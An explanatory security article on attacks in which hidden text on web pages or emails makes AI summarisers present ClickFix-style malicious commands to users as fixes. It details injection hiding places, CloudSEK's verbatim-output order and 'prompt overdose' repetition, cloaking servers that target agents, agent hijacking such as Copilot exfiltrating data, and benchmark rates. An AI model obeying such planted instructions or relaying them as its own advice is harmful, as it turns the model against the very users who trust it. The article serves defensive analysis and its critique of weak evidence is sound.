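# When an AI agent's output is the attack: summaries that pass malicious commands to people as fixes

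## What does it mean for an agent's output to be the attack?

An AI agent is a system that reads outside material, such as web pages, emails and files, and uses tools to carry out a task for a person. A summariser is a simpler AI tool, often part of a browser or email program, that condenses a page, message or document. Because both read text written by strangers, they are exposed to indirect prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in the material and the system follows them as if they came from its user. Security research has mostly dealt with injected instructions that make an agent do damage itself, for instance by sending private files to an attacker. But planted text can also make the system give its user bad advice, and the user then does the damage by following it.

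Suppose an employee opens a long page about a software fault and asks her browser's summariser for the main points. Most of the summary is accurate, but a line near the end advises her to run a command on her computer to "resolve the issue", with the command ready to copy. She runs it, and it downloads malware from a server the attacker controls. This example is invented, but the security company CloudSEK has built a similar demonstration.

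### Five steps from the page to the harm

The attacker first plants text where the summariser will read it, which may be on their own page, in a comment on someone else's page, or in an email. Often the text is hidden from people viewing the page but readable by software that extracts its contents. *AI Agent Traps*, a Google DeepMind paper of March 2026 by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, lists several hiding places, including a page's styling, the comments in its code and the labels meant for screen readers. Hiding the text helps the attacker but isn't essential. The paper also covers injections in ordinary, visible parts of a page, and a person who asked for a summary to avoid reading the page may well never look at them.

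Next, the summariser extracts the page's text and passes it to a language model along with the employee's request, so the model receives her words and the attacker's together. Etay Maor of the security vendor Cato Networks writes in SecurityWeek's *When Information Becomes the Attack Surface* that this step is weak because a system that fails to keep data separate from instructions may start to process instructions it found in the data.

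The third step is the output. In the employee's case, it contains no malware, confidential data or forbidden transfer, and it does harm only if a person acts on it. A malware scanner therefore has no file to examine, and data-loss prevention, the checks meant to stop confidential data from leaving, has nothing to block. A different filter, one that compares addresses in the summary with a blocklist, could stop the command if it pointed to a listed server, but an attacker can get past that check by registering a new address.

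The attack also relies on trust. The human overseer, the person who reads an agent's output and decides what to do or approve, is the user in this case. She may trust the malicious command because she chose the tool and asked the question, and the rest of the answer was right. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's advice, also helps the attacker.

In the last step, she acts on the output. She might run a command, phone a number or change the bank details on a payment. Whatever she does, she uses her own permissions, and the company's logs show an employee using a computer she is allowed to use.

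All five steps have to succeed, so the chance of harm is the product of the chances at each step. As a made-up example, if the planted command reaches the summary in half of all attempts and one reader in twenty then runs it, the attacker succeeds in 2.5 per cent of attempts. That rate is low for an attack on one chosen victim, but if 100,000 people summarise the page, it means 2,500 compromised computers. A demonstration that stops at the output doesn't measure the two human steps, where most attempts may fail.

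### How it differs from phishing and from hijacking

In ordinary phishing, the attacker contacts the victim directly by email, text message or phone. The victim can check the sender's address and question anything odd about the message, as employers train their staff to do. Phishers therefore put much of their effort into impersonating someone else. Nearly 85 per cent of the phishing emails that people reported to Microsoft between April and June 2026 involved some impersonation, according to InfoCom's *Η AI επιταχύνει τις κυβερνοεπιθέσεις και αυξάνει την πίεση στις επιχειρήσεις* (2026), a Greek trade-press account of Microsoft's annual security report. An attacker who works through a summariser has less need to impersonate anyone, because the employee's own tool delivers the advice.

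The difference is one of degree. A summary that reads "the page asks visitors to run the following command" still gives the employee a hint that a stranger is behind the request. The employee loses even that hint if the summariser drops the attribution and presents the command as its own recommendation.

In agent hijacking, by contrast, the agent does the damage and nobody needs to persuade a person of anything. Franklin and colleagues cite a case study in which a single crafted email caused Microsoft's M365 Copilot to get past its internal classifiers and send the privileged material it held to a destination under the attacker's control. Measured success rates for hijacking vary a great deal with the set-up:

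- In evaluations by NIST, the US standards institute, malicious instructions succeeded 57 per cent of the time on average across five tasks, as SecurityWeek reports.
- Among the studies that Franklin and colleagues collect, one found rates above 80 per cent across five agents with access to a browser and an operating system, while another, which used simulated banking tasks, found about 20 per cent.
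- They also cite a benchmark called WASP, in which simple injections partly diverted agents in up to 86 per cent of scenarios but achieved the attacker's full goal far less often.

None of these numbers carries over to the employee's case, since none includes a person who has to be convinced.

The two attacks also have different limits. A hijacked agent can do only what its access allows, so the usual advice, which Maor repeats, is to give an agent only the data and tools its task requires. A summariser that can only read and write text is nearly useless to a hijacker, but it can still give a reader bad advice. The possible harm then depends on the permissions of the reader, who may be a system administrator. Removing an agent's tools is therefore a good remedy for hijacking but does little to prevent an attack through its output. However, an attacker who uses the output depends on the reader,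 who can refuse to follow the advice.

### ClickFix, the fraud that supplies the last step

Criminals already get people to attack their own computers, with or without AI. In ClickFix, a fraud that first appeared in 2024, they show people a false problem and present a malicious command as the fix. The victim copies the command and pastes it into one of the system's own dialogs. TechTarget's *ClickFix and removable media lead malware delivery methods* says the false problem usually appears as an error message, an update notice or a CAPTCHA, the test that asks visitors to prove they are human. Criminals have mostly spread these lures through compromised websites, but the security vendor ReliaQuest, whose quarterly report TechTarget summarises, has recently seen a shift towards email. It has also seen the method, once aimed mainly at Windows, deliver malware to Apple computers.

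The fraud gets past many defences because the victim runs the command. Mail filters look for dangerous attachments and links, but a ClickFix lure on a website need not involve an email. A scanner that inspects downloaded files has nothing to inspect before the command runs. The program that executes the command is a legitimate part of the operating system, and an authorised user enters the instruction. Microsoft's *MDDR 2025 Government Executive Summary* (2025) lists ClickFix among the year's widely adopted techniques and notes that it bypasses traditional phishing protections. Monitoring software can still watch for what the malware does once it arrives, but ReliaQuest's first recommendation is to train people never to paste commands into such dialogs. The employee with her summary has probably heard a similar rule about pop-ups and strange websites, but she may not apply it to her own assistant.

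*17,000 URLs Reveal How ClickFix Turns Trusted Websites Into Malware Traps* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that ClickFix accounted for 47 per cent of the initial-access cases (an intruder's first foothold) that Microsoft's Defender Experts service handled in 2025. This figure covers only that service's caseload and shouldn't be read as a share of all break-ins. Microsoft's incident-response team, which evidently counts different things, traced only 28 per cent of breaches to phishing and social engineering of every kind, compared with 18 per cent to unpatched web systems and 12 per cent to exposed remote services.

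The evidence for July 2025 to June 2026 is less clear. Microsoft (2026), in its latest Digital Defense Report, names ClickFix-style social engineering among the techniques that keep people "a heavily exploited initial-access path". InfoCom reports that user execution, valid accounts, social engineering and phishing together accounted for 73.3 per cent of initial-access attempts, but that total includes both ClickFix and stolen passwords. Phishing rose from 7 to 23 per cent of incidents between the 2025 and 2026 reports while social engineering fell from 15 to 7, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes*. The fall in social engineering is weak evidence that ClickFix is declining, because Microsoft treats "user execution" as a separate category, and a fraud in which the user executes a command could be counted under either.

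Security vendors, which sell protection against ClickFix, report no decline in its use. ReliaQuest ranked it the leading method of malware delivery from March to May 2026, up from second place in the previous three months. ESET (2026), reporting on December 2025 to May 2026, found that the technique had spread to browser extensions, cloud sign-in and AI-themed help pages. Attackers use these help pages, which abuse the domains of well-known AI companies, to publish AI-generated troubleshooting advice for faults that do not exist. ESET also reports that its detections of "this vector" more than doubled from one half-year to the next, but the phrase follows a sentence on ConsentFix, a variant that hijacks cloud accounts through legitimate login screens, so the doubling may apply only to that variant.

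Criminals have already shown that many people will run a command if a plausible message presents it as a fix. If a criminal planted such a message in an AI agent's summary, it would reach people from the agent rather than directly from the criminal.

### The human overseer as the target

The idea of attacking an AI system through the content it reads is a few years old. *AI Agent Traps*, by Franklin and colleagues, cites Greshake and colleagues (2023) for indirect prompt injection and its central technique, which is to alter the environment rather than the model so that the system's own abilities serve the attacker. The paper adds a classification of hostile content into six classes, based on which part of an agent's operation the attacker targets.

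| Class of trap | Target | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Content injection | What the agent perceives | Commands in parts of a page that a viewer cannot see |
| Semantic manipulation | How it reasons | Authoritative or emotional wording that tilts its conclusions |
| Cognitive state | What it remembers and learns | False statements in a document store that it searches |
| Behavioural control | What it does | Orders to find private data and send it out |
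| Systemic | Many agents at once | A fabricated financial report that sets off a chain of selling |
| Human-in-the-loop | The human overseer | A harmless-looking technical summary that a non-expert approves |

The employee's case belongs in the last row. In human-in-the-loop traps, Franklin and colleagues write, "the agent is the vector and the ultimate target is the human overseer". The class also includes outputs that wear reviewers down until they approve whatever comes next (approval fatigue) and summaries that win consent for something the agent will then do itself. The employee instead decides and carries out the action herself, so a rule that agents must ask permission before doing anything risky would not have helped her.

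Her case also fits two rows, since hidden text on a page is content injection. Franklin and colleagues accept that their classes may overlap, and this overlap helps in judging how much is known about each half of the chain. Researchers have studied the first half, from planted text to altered output, fairly well, but the paper contains little about the second half, from output to human action. Franklin and colleagues divide the other five classes into eighteen named techniques and give the human-in-the-loop class none. As early evidence they offer one incident report, on a summariser that repeated ransomware commands as a fix, and an argument by other researchers that injections could lead agents to insert phishing links into their answers. They describe the systematic targeting of overseers as "largely unexplored" and count the class among the more theoretical ones.

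Matija Franklin, the paper's first author, has made a stronger claim in public. "Every type of trap has documented proof-of-concept attacks," he wrote on X, as quoted in The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps"*. The two statements are compatible, because a proof of concept establishes that a summariser can emit the advice but doesn't measure how many people would follow it.

A later figure suggests that these attacks may be less theoretical than the literature implies. Microsoft (2026), in a digest of its Digital Defense Report for security chiefs, puts malicious link injection at 52 per cent of the attack activity it observed against AI workloads on Azure, its cloud platform, compared with 16 per cent for jailbreaks. The figure does not separate links that an assistant shows to its user, which would be attacks on the overseer, from links that the agent opens by itself, which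 would be ordinary hijackings.

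## How does hidden text become advice in a summary?

To produce the employee's summary, her summariser fetches the page, extracts the text, joins that text to her request and has a language model generate an answer. An email assistant does the same with a message. The attacker's passage has to get through every step, and by the end little shows where it came from.

### The page on the screen and the text in the model

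A web page arrives as code that mixes the article's text with display instructions and other material visitors don't need to see. The employee's browser turns this code into the page she sees. A summariser that runs as a browser extension can work from the copy she already has open, but one that runs on a company's server usually requests its own copy, and the site may send it something different. Franklin and colleagues cite Zychlinski (2025), who describes a server that checks each visitor's browser, network address and behaviour for signs of an AI agent. The server sends suspected agents a page that looks the same but contains injected instructions, so the employee could search the code of her own copy and find nothing wrong.

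Most of the gap between what a person sees and what the model reads arises when a tool extracts the page's content, and its size depends on the method the developer chose. The simplest tools pass the raw code to the model, including the comments programmers leave for one another and the descriptions they write for search engines. Other tools take the displayed text from the browser. This drops the comments and descriptions but can keep white words on a white background, or fully transparent ones, because the browser still lays them out. A tool that works from a screenshot gets roughly what a person would see, though Franklin and colleagues cite experiments in which image changes too faint for people to notice carried instructions to the model. They also cite Xiong and colleagues (2025), who altered font files so that the letters on the screen differed from the characters in the code.

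Emails have the same weakness, since most use the same kind of code as web pages. Spammers have long hidden text in messages to get them past filters. According to Libraesva, an email security vendor, attackers now use these tricks to hide text from the recipient while her AI tools still receive it.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) lists 7,887 injections on live websites in HTTP headers, the technical information that a server sends along with a page. It also lists 356 in HTML comments, about 4.7 per cent of the injections in page bodies, and 221 in metadata tags. A summariser that works only from the page itself would never receive the injections in the headers, so a count of injections on the web overstates how many could reach a summary.

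### Why the model may obey the page

Once it has the text, the summariser assembles a prompt, which is everything the model receives. The prompt typically contains the developer's standing instructions, the employee's request and the extracted page, perhaps with markers showing where the page begins and ends. *The Promptware Kill Chain*, a February 2026 essay by Bruce Schneier and three co-authors on Schneier on Security, explains why such markers offer limited protection. Conventional computer systems strictly separate program code from data, but a language model processes all its input as a single sequence of tokens, or word fragments. Nothing in its architecture enforces a distinction between a trusted instruction and an untrusted document.

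Developers train their models to give some parts of the prompt priority over others, so Schneier and his co-authors go too far when they claim that a malicious instruction in a document has "the same authority as a system command". If this training had no effect, planted instructions would succeed about as often as the developer's own, but their measured success rates range from well under 1 per cent to more than 80. The security company Guardio is more careful, saying in Infosecurity Magazine's *“PromptFix” Attacks Could Supercharge Agentic AI Threats* that attackers rely on a model's inability to "fully distinguish" instructions from ordinary content. The model learned to separate the two from examples, and an attacker can look for wording that the examples did not cover.

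Summarising poses its own difficulty because honest pages are full of instructions. A help page about the employee's software fault ought to tell her which settings to change, and a good summary ought to repeat it. A planted passage can therefore enter the summary in two ways. If it tells the model to include it in the answer, the model may obey. If it describes a false fix in the style of the article, the model may report it as part of the article's content. Training against prompt injection should make the model less likely to obey, but it has no obvious effect on whether the model repeats a false fix, so even a model that never obeyed a web page could still pass one on.

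### An order to the model and forty copies of the advice

CloudSEK's demonstration page contained two kinds of hidden text. The first was an instruction to the summariser to output one section word for word and leave out everything else. The second was that section, a set of ClickFix steps. CloudSEK repeated the steps dozens of times, a technique it calls "prompt overdose".

An order of this kind works because the model follows it, and it can work even if it appears only once. In a 2025 study by two researchers at Manipal University Jaipur, a single hidden instruction to write like a pirate turned a neutral summary of customer reviews into pirate talk, though the visible page was unchanged. An order can also control the form of the output. If it makes the model copy a passage word for word, the model has no opportunity to say that the passage came from the page.

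Repetition changes the proportions of the input. Suppose the employee's page has 600 visible words and the attacker hides an 80-word passage in it 40 times:

- With all the copies, the model receives 3,800 words, of which the attacker wrote 3,200, or 84 per cent.
- If the summariser first removes duplicates, it receives 680 words, of which the attacker wrote 80, or 12 per cent.

The employee sees the same 600 words in both cases.

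It is less clear what the attacker gains from the larger share. CloudSEK asserts that repeating the passage pushes legitimate content aside and gives the passage more weight in the model's attention mechanism, which determines how much each part of the input affects each word of the output. But CloudSEK did not measure attention or describe a trial with a single copy of the passage, so its demonstration cannot separate the effect of the copies from that of the order.

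The crowding-out claim is doubtful if taken literally. The 3,800 words come to roughly 5,000 tokens, and many current models accept hundreds of thousands, so all 600 visible words would still fit. They would be lost only if the tool cut long pages to a fixed length and the hidden copies came first. Repetition might still help the attacker. Writers repeat what they consider important, so a model that learned from their writing may give repeated points more prominence. Position may matter too. Franklin and colleagues cite research in which models made better use of information at the beginning or end of a long input than in the middle, and an attacker who scatters copies throughout the page is likely to have one in a favourable place. But a filter can easily find forty identical paragraphs.

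Forcepoint, another security vendor, has come closer to testing the effect of quantity. In *Invisible Prompts Turn AI Summaries into Attack Vectors*, Kumar reports that the same page yielded either a harmless summary or one with embedded commands, depending on how much concealed text the model processed. He gives no figures. Processing more of the text could have given the model more copies, or it could have determined whether the model received the order at all. A proper test would compare many summaries of each of four versions of the page, with the order alone, the copies alone, both or neither.

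### What the summary removes and what it adds

Provenance is the record of which source, and which part of it, a statement came from. The summariser starts to lose this record before the model generates any text. When a tool reduces a page to plain text, it discards colour, size and position, so the model cannot detect that a sentence was white text on a white background. Raw code keeps that evidence but lets in more hidden text, so developers must choose between admitting less hidden text and giving the model a chance to detect that it was hidden.

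The summary removes most of the remaining warning signs, such as the sender's address, an unfamiliar site name, a crude layout or a pop-up that appears for no reason. Attackers often write badly or in capitals, and a model that rewrites their text in its own words corrects the grammar and calms the tone.

The advice is now in the assistant's voice, and it seems relevant because it looks like an answer to the employee's question. If the summary also reduces a long page to five points, she will reasonably assume that those five matter most.

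A link to the source does not fully solve this problem. If the employee follows it, she finds 600 harmless words and no mention of a command. She might take the absence as a warning or assume she overlooked the passage.

Academic peer review offers a close parallel. Franklin and colleagues cite Keuper (2025), who showed that authors can hide white or tiny text in a manuscript, and that this text survives conversion from PDF and significantly inflates language models' acceptance recommendations. An editor who relied on such a recommendation could not tell that the author's hidden text had influenced it.

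### How often it worked on older models

Verma and Yadav (2025) ran the pirate experiment in *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs*, the most direct test of hidden text in web summaries. They built 282 static pages, including news articles, product listings and privacy policies, in matched pairs of one clean and one injected version. Each injected page hid its text in one of eight places, chosen at random. An automated browser extracted each page's raw code and visible text, and two models, Meta's Llama 4 Scout and Google's Gemma 9B, each wrote a one-paragraph summary from both. Each summary was then checked by hand for signs that the injection had worked.

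The injections worked on 41 of 140 injected pages with Llama (29 per cent) and on 22 of 140 with Gemma (16 per cent). Franklin and colleagues describe the study as one of 280 pages, but only half of those carried injections. All but two of the successes used transparent text, comments or metadata tags. None used labels for screen readers, although both papers give these as an example of a hiding place.

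The study shows that hidden text can change a summary, but its success rates are a poor guide to the risk of malicious advice. A change of tone could count as a success, and a model that follows an instruction to talk like a pirate may still be trained to refuse to recommend a malicious command. Verma and Yadav also always supplied the raw code, so hidden text reached the model more reliably than it would through a tool that extracts only displayed text. Their automatic similarity scores add little evidence. On average, the summaries of clean and injected pages scored about 0.3 for shared wording and 0.7 for similarity of meaning, where 1 would be a perfect match. These scores were almost the same for both models, even though injections succeeded nearly twice as often with Llama. Two summaries of the same clean page would also differ somewhat, but the study didn't measure by how much.

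WASP, the benchmark behind the 86 per cent figure, instead tests what web agents do on working copies of Reddit and of GitLab, a site for software projects. The attacker can only do what an ordinary member could, such as post a comment, so the injections are in plain view. A second language model judges whether the agent has strayed from the user's task, and a fixed rule checks whether the attacker's goal, such as deleting a project, was achieved in the end.

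Agents strayed in 17 to 86 per cent of cases across thirteen combinations of model, software and defence, with a median of 50, but they completed the attacker's goal in at most 17 per cent. OpenAI's o1, which is trained to give web content the lowest priority, had the highest rate of both. WASP attributes much of the gap between straying and success to the agents' limited skill, which it calls "security through incompetence". A deletion takes several correct clicks, and the agents often failed partway through. Such incompetence would not protect the employee, because a summariser only has to write one sentence.

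The original test may also have been too easy. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) points out that an agent could do one of WASP's standard tasks, posting a fixed comment, without reading the text that held the injection. The paper replaces it with a task in which the right comment depends on that text. A summariser always faces this harder case because it has to read the whole page.

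A newer benchmark suggests that attackers benefit from knowing the user's task. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, injections diverted six models in 25 per cent of tasks on average, from 13 per cent for GPT-5 to 43 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Tailoring the injection to the user's task could multiply its success sixfold. Attackers normally have to guess at the task, but those who plant text for a summariser already know that the user will ask for a summary.

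### Figures for 2026 models

All these rates are out of date. Verma and Yadav tested models from 2024 and 2025, WASP's are no newer, and developers have since worked hard on the problem. The best recent results are in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the main comparison. The test, from the AI security company Gray Swan, measures the probability that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts.

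| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 20.8% |

On a single attempt, the rate for Opus 5 was 0.2 per cent. Anthropic has an interest in a table that its own models lead, but Gray Swan also works with Anthropic's competitors. Staff from Gray Swan, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic jointly wrote a report on a large public injection competition (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The same system card gives a success rate of zero for attacks on browser agents across 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Those scenarios are not a random sample of attacks, and attackers will keep inventing new ones. Even with a random sample, that result would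 be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2 per cent. The Decoder also notes that OpenAI admitted the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

Attack success rates depend heavily on the setting, even for a single model. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that all 200 attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.6 in a constrained coding environment failed. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, the success rate was 17.8 per cent for a single attempt and 78.6 per cent when attackers had 200 attempts. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1 per cent. For Opus 4.8, VentureBeat gives 7.03 per cent per attempt in coding, or 2.09 per cent with safeguards, and about 31 per cent in a browser before safeguards engaged. The tests used different attacks, so the higher coding figure for Opus 4.8 does not mean that it is weaker than Opus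 4.6.

Safeguards can matter as much as the model. In late 2025, Anthropic reported that an adaptive attacker succeeded in 8.0 per cent of browser attacks on Opus 4.5 with no extra protection, and in 1.4 per cent with improved safeguards. Another company that builds a summariser on the same model may not have those safeguards. It may also choose a smaller, cheaper model, and Schneier on Security notes that the other variants of GPT-5.6 were less robust than Sol.

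For an attacker who can rehearse, the success rate over many attempts matters more than the rate for one. A criminal who wants to reach a summariser's users can open an account, test many versions of a passage in private and publish only one that works. If each attempt against Opus 4.6 had an independent 17.8 per cent chance of success, at least one of 25 would succeed more than 99 per cent of the time. The actual figure after 200 attempts was 78.6 per cent, so attacks must have succeeded early in some scenarios and failed every time in others.

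Even so, none of these figures gives the chance that the employee's summary will contain the malicious command. They combine attacks meant to change an agent's actions with attacks meant to put a sentence in its answer. They also measure whether models obey instructions on a page, and a model that obeys none of them might still report a false fix it found there.

### When the attack fails

The attack fails most simply when the tool removes the hidden text during extraction, so the model never receives it. CloudSEK lists this as a limitation of its work, which assumes that the summariser processes the page without cleaning it first. This filtering leaves in any false fix that is in the visible part of the page.

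If the text does get through, the model may still write an ordinary summary that leaves it out, as happened on most of the pages in Verma and Yadav's study. The employee is safe, but she doesn't learn that the page was hostile, and the attacker can keep trying with almost no effort.

The best outcome for the employee is a summary that flags the passage as suspicious, for example by saying that the page contains hidden instructions to AI tools. A clear warning gives her reason to distrust the whole page and something to report to her security team. Anthropic uses separate programs called classifiers to look for injections, including hidden text, and adjust the model's behaviour when they find one. Neither Verma and Yadav nor WASP counts warnings to users separately, so an injection they record as failed may have left the user either warned or unaware.

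## What did the ransomware-summary demonstration show?

In August 2025, CloudSEK published a web page that made a commercial summariser tell its user to run a command. This is the most cited example of a summary that carries an attack. The command was a harmless stand-in for one that would install ransomware, malware that locks a victim's files until they pay. CloudSEK presented the work as a proof of concept, but some later accounts have treated it as an incident, or as something criminals already do.

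### The page and the two summarisers

Dharani Sanjaiy, the CloudSEK researcher who wrote up the work, used a page that showed a few paragraphs of dense biomedical prose on neuromuscular signalling and immune feedback loops. The page also contained the hidden order to the summariser and the many hidden copies of a set of ClickFix steps. Because CloudSEK repeated both the order and the steps, it is even harder to tell which of them produced the result.

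The steps were to copy an encoded command, paste it into a Windows system dialog and press Enter. The decoded command is only the name of a standard utility that displays the current user's account name. The encoded version also appears to use the wrong character format for the program that would run it, so a reader who followed the steps would probably have seen an error message.

CloudSEK first tested the page on Sider.ai, a commercial AI tool, and the summary gave the user the steps as advice. It then repeated the test with a summariser extension that its own researchers built. It reports that this summary also gave the steps and did not mention the biomedical text.

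Some summaries mixed the attacker's instructions with other material from the document. In one that CloudSEK quotes, the tool offered a way to "resolve the issue", gave the command, and then added that the document also mentioned research into neuromuscular signalling. CloudSEK regards this as a flaw in the attack because the extra material dilutes the instructions.

The mixed summary may be more convincing to a human reader, though. Someone who asks for the main points of a biomedical page and receives only computer instructions could reasonably think the tool has malfunctioned. The mixed version at least shows that the tool processed the page. Both versions are odd because the page contains no issue to resolve. A criminal would presumably choose a more suitable subject, such as the software fault the employee was reading about. CloudSEK was trying to maximise its control over the model's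 output rather than to persuade a person.

### How often it worked

CloudSEK says the steps appeared alone "in the majority of cases", but gives neither the number of trials nor the success rate. The phrase could describe very different results. If the steps appeared alone in three of five summaries, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent, whereas 95 of 100 would narrow that range to about 89 to 98 per cent.

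It is also unclear what happened in the remaining cases. The only other outcome CloudSEK describes is the mixed summary, which still contained the command, and CloudSEK calls the injected steps "reliably present". Taken literally, this means the attack never failed outright. But CloudSEK introduces its main example as "the successful test case shown", which suggests there may have been unsuccessful ones. It predicts that better wording could produce summaries containing only the steps close to 100 per cent of the time, but reports no test of this.

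These gaps barely weaken the basic finding. An ordinary summary of a page on neuromuscular signalling would not tell the reader to run a Windows command, so even one such output is good evidence that hidden text can reach a user as advice. The missing numbers are needed to estimate how often this would happen, or to tell whether one summariser is safer than another.

### Is every summariser vulnerable?

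CloudSEK draws a much broader conclusion from its second test, that "any summarization system ingesting raw, un-sanitized HTML remains susceptible". HTML is the code in which web pages arrive. CloudSEK's evidence comes from only two tools, which were not chosen at random, and it built one of them. Even if both had been chosen at random, the result would be compatible with only 22 per cent of summarisers being vulnerable, because the chance of picking two vulnerable tools would then be about 5 per cent.

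The test with the home-made extension makes it less likely that the result came from a peculiarity of Sider.ai. But CloudSEK chose what text the extension passed to its model, so it could ensure that the hidden text got through. CloudSEK also does not name the language model behind either tool. If both used the same one, the second test would provide little evidence of how other models behave.

CloudSEK may have tested more tools than it shows. In its list of limitations, it mentions "a select number" of them, including email clients, browser extensions and web-based services. Yet it names only Sider.ai and gives no result for any email client, even though email is prominent in its account of the threat. It also concedes in the list that results may differ for models with stricter content moderation, smaller context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once) or specialised training.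 That is hard to reconcile with a claim about "any" system.

The claim is plausible if "susceptible" means that the attack could sometimes succeed, because no developer has shown a model to be perfectly resistant. If it means that the attack will usually succeed, other evidence counts against it. Verma and Yadav also supplied raw code, and most of their injections failed, though they did not use CloudSEK's repetition. Kumar got both harmless and malicious summaries from a single page. CloudSEK is inconsistent about which meaning it intends. It describes the summariser as "a deterministic conduit" for the attacker's instructions, but later lists the "non-deterministic behavior" of language models as a limitation.

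### The untested half of the attack

CloudSEK's test ended once the AI had produced its summary. CloudSEK ran no ransomware, asked no participants to follow the advice and reports no victims, so it has no figure for how often readers would follow the advice.

The test also left out several practical obstacles. A criminal would have to bring people to the page, and CloudSEK discusses doing this through search-engine manipulation and social media but tested neither. Any real malware would have to get past the security software on the victim's computer. A working command might also be harder to relay than the stand-in, because it would have to fetch and start a program, and a model or filter that let the name of a harmless utility through might block that.

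Three of the five limitations that CloudSEK lists concern the evidence: the variability of models, the small number of tools and the assumption that nothing removes the hidden text first. The other two are possible benign uses of the technique and an arms race between attackers and defenders. The list omits the fact that nobody measured how readers would react, and CloudSEK does not suggest a study with human participants for future research.

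This omission is serious because CloudSEK's case for the danger depends largely on how people behave. CloudSEK argues that people are more likely to follow steps that seem to come from an assistant than steps from a stranger, and that non-technical users could therefore start a ransomware infection. The argument is reasonable, but CloudSEK did not measure how often people follow steps from either source.

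CloudSEK can point to the success of ordinary ClickFix. Microsoft's *Think before you ClickFix* (2025) describes one campaign, still active in June 2025, that spread malware called Lampion:

- The attackers emailed a compressed file that led the recipient to a fake website of the Portuguese tax authority.
- The site persuaded the visitor to run a command, which downloaded the first of several malicious scripts.
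- The campaign targeted government, education, transport and finance organisations, and Microsoft also saw it in other countries, including France, Hungary and Mexico.

The Lampion attackers did not use a summariser, so their campaign is only weak evidence about summaries. People who ask for a summary expect only to read, so they may be less ready to act than visitors to a tax website, who expect to complete some procedure. But readers of a summary may also trust the tool more, and only a test with people could show which effect is larger.

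### From proof of concept to "documented case"

CloudSEK did not claim that criminals were using its technique. It described what would follow "if threat actors adopt" it, and urged companies to prepare before attackers put such methods into practice. It speculated that criminals could take up the technique within weeks and might even sell it as a kit.

Some of the early coverage kept this distinction. *ClickFix Attack Tricks AI Summaries Into Pushing Malware*, a security forum post by ForgottenSeer 116559, reproduced a trade-press report from the day of publication that repeatedly calls the work a proof of concept. The report also describes real ClickFix attacks for context, including one that briefly put malicious code on more than 100 car dealers' websites. It does not link those attacks to AI summaries, though a hurried reader could easily confuse the two.

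Other accounts misreported the demonstration. iTnews' *AI summarisers open to 'ClickFix' social engineering attacks* correctly reports that the command was harmless and that some summaries mixed it with the visible text. But it also says that CloudSEK "successfully manipulated multiple commercial summarisation tools", including browser extensions and web-based services. CloudSEK shows the attack succeeding on one commercial tool. iTnews' list resembles the one in CloudSEK's limitations, where CloudSEK says that it tested such tools, but not that the attack worked on each of them.

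Daily Security Review's *AI Summary Injection Turns Summaries into Malware Delivery* goes further by adding attackers and victims, though it keeps the phrase "proof-of-concept". It opens by stating that "threat actors are using a new technique", and it attributes to CloudSEK's researchers the claim that the method "has been used to trick users" into running commands that lead to ransomware infections. CloudSEK reports no such users.

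Franklin and colleagues almost certainly cite CloudSEK's demonstration, though indirectly, as early evidence of attacks on the human overseer. They cite an "incident report", and the reference leads to an entry in the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which belongs to the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. The entry's identifier begins with the date 25 August 2025, and Franklin and colleagues describe invisible text, page styling and ransomware steps that a summariser repeats as a "fix". The date and details closely match CloudSEK's demonstration.

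The entry that Franklin and colleagues cite from the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is a digest of press coverage of CloudSEK's test, not the result of an investigation. The OECD describes the monitor on its front page as an "automated media discourse monitor". According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the data comes from a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event.

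The word "incident" also suggests more than the monitor can support. The OECD defines AI incidents as actual harms and AI hazards as potential dangers, and under these definitions a demonstration without victims should be a hazard. Franklin and colleagues do not say which label the entry carries, but even the label "incident" would not establish that anyone suffered harm, because the monitor applies the definitions loosely. Its treatment of other security research makes this clear:

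- The OECD's *Prompt Injection Vulnerability in OpenAI's Atlas Browser Exposes Users to Security Risks* (2025) counts a flaw in a browser as an incident on the grounds of "realized or imminent harm".
- The OECD's *Google Gemini AI Vulnerable to ASCII Smuggling Attacks, No Fix Planned* (2025) does the same for a flaw involving hidden text, on the grounds that it "has been exploited or is exploitable".
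- The OECD's *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025) is more careful, and notes that the software is a proof of concept that has caused no actual harm.

In the first two entries, a possible harm can count as an actual one because of the word "or". The monitor also carries a warning not to report its contents as the official views of the OECD. The warning appears, for example, above the AI-generated summary in the OECD's *PromptFix Attacks Expose Critical Vulnerabilities in Agentic AI Browsers* (2025), an entry on another demonstration by security researchers from the same week in August.

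Franklin and colleagues keep part of CloudSEK's caution. They write that hidden text "can" make summarisers repeat the commands, and they call their examples "suggestive". But they leave out the harmless stand-in and the small number of tools, and they add that users "are likely to follow" the instructions. CloudSEK claimed only that people are more likely to follow an assistant than a stranger. That would be true if 2 per cent obeyed the assistant and 1 per cent obeyed the stranger, though obedience would be unlikely in both cases. Because Franklin and colleagues cite the monitor instead of CloudSEK, readers who follow the citation find a summary of news reports and not CloudSEK's list of limitations.

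CloudSEK's test involved no criminal, victim or real ransomware, so Matija Franklin's remark on X about "proof-of-concept attacks", quoted by The Decoder, fits the evidence better than his paper's wording does. The news site Decrypt later wrote of "one documented case" in which the output was instructions for installing ransomware. Without the words "proof of concept", a reader will naturally picture a real attack.

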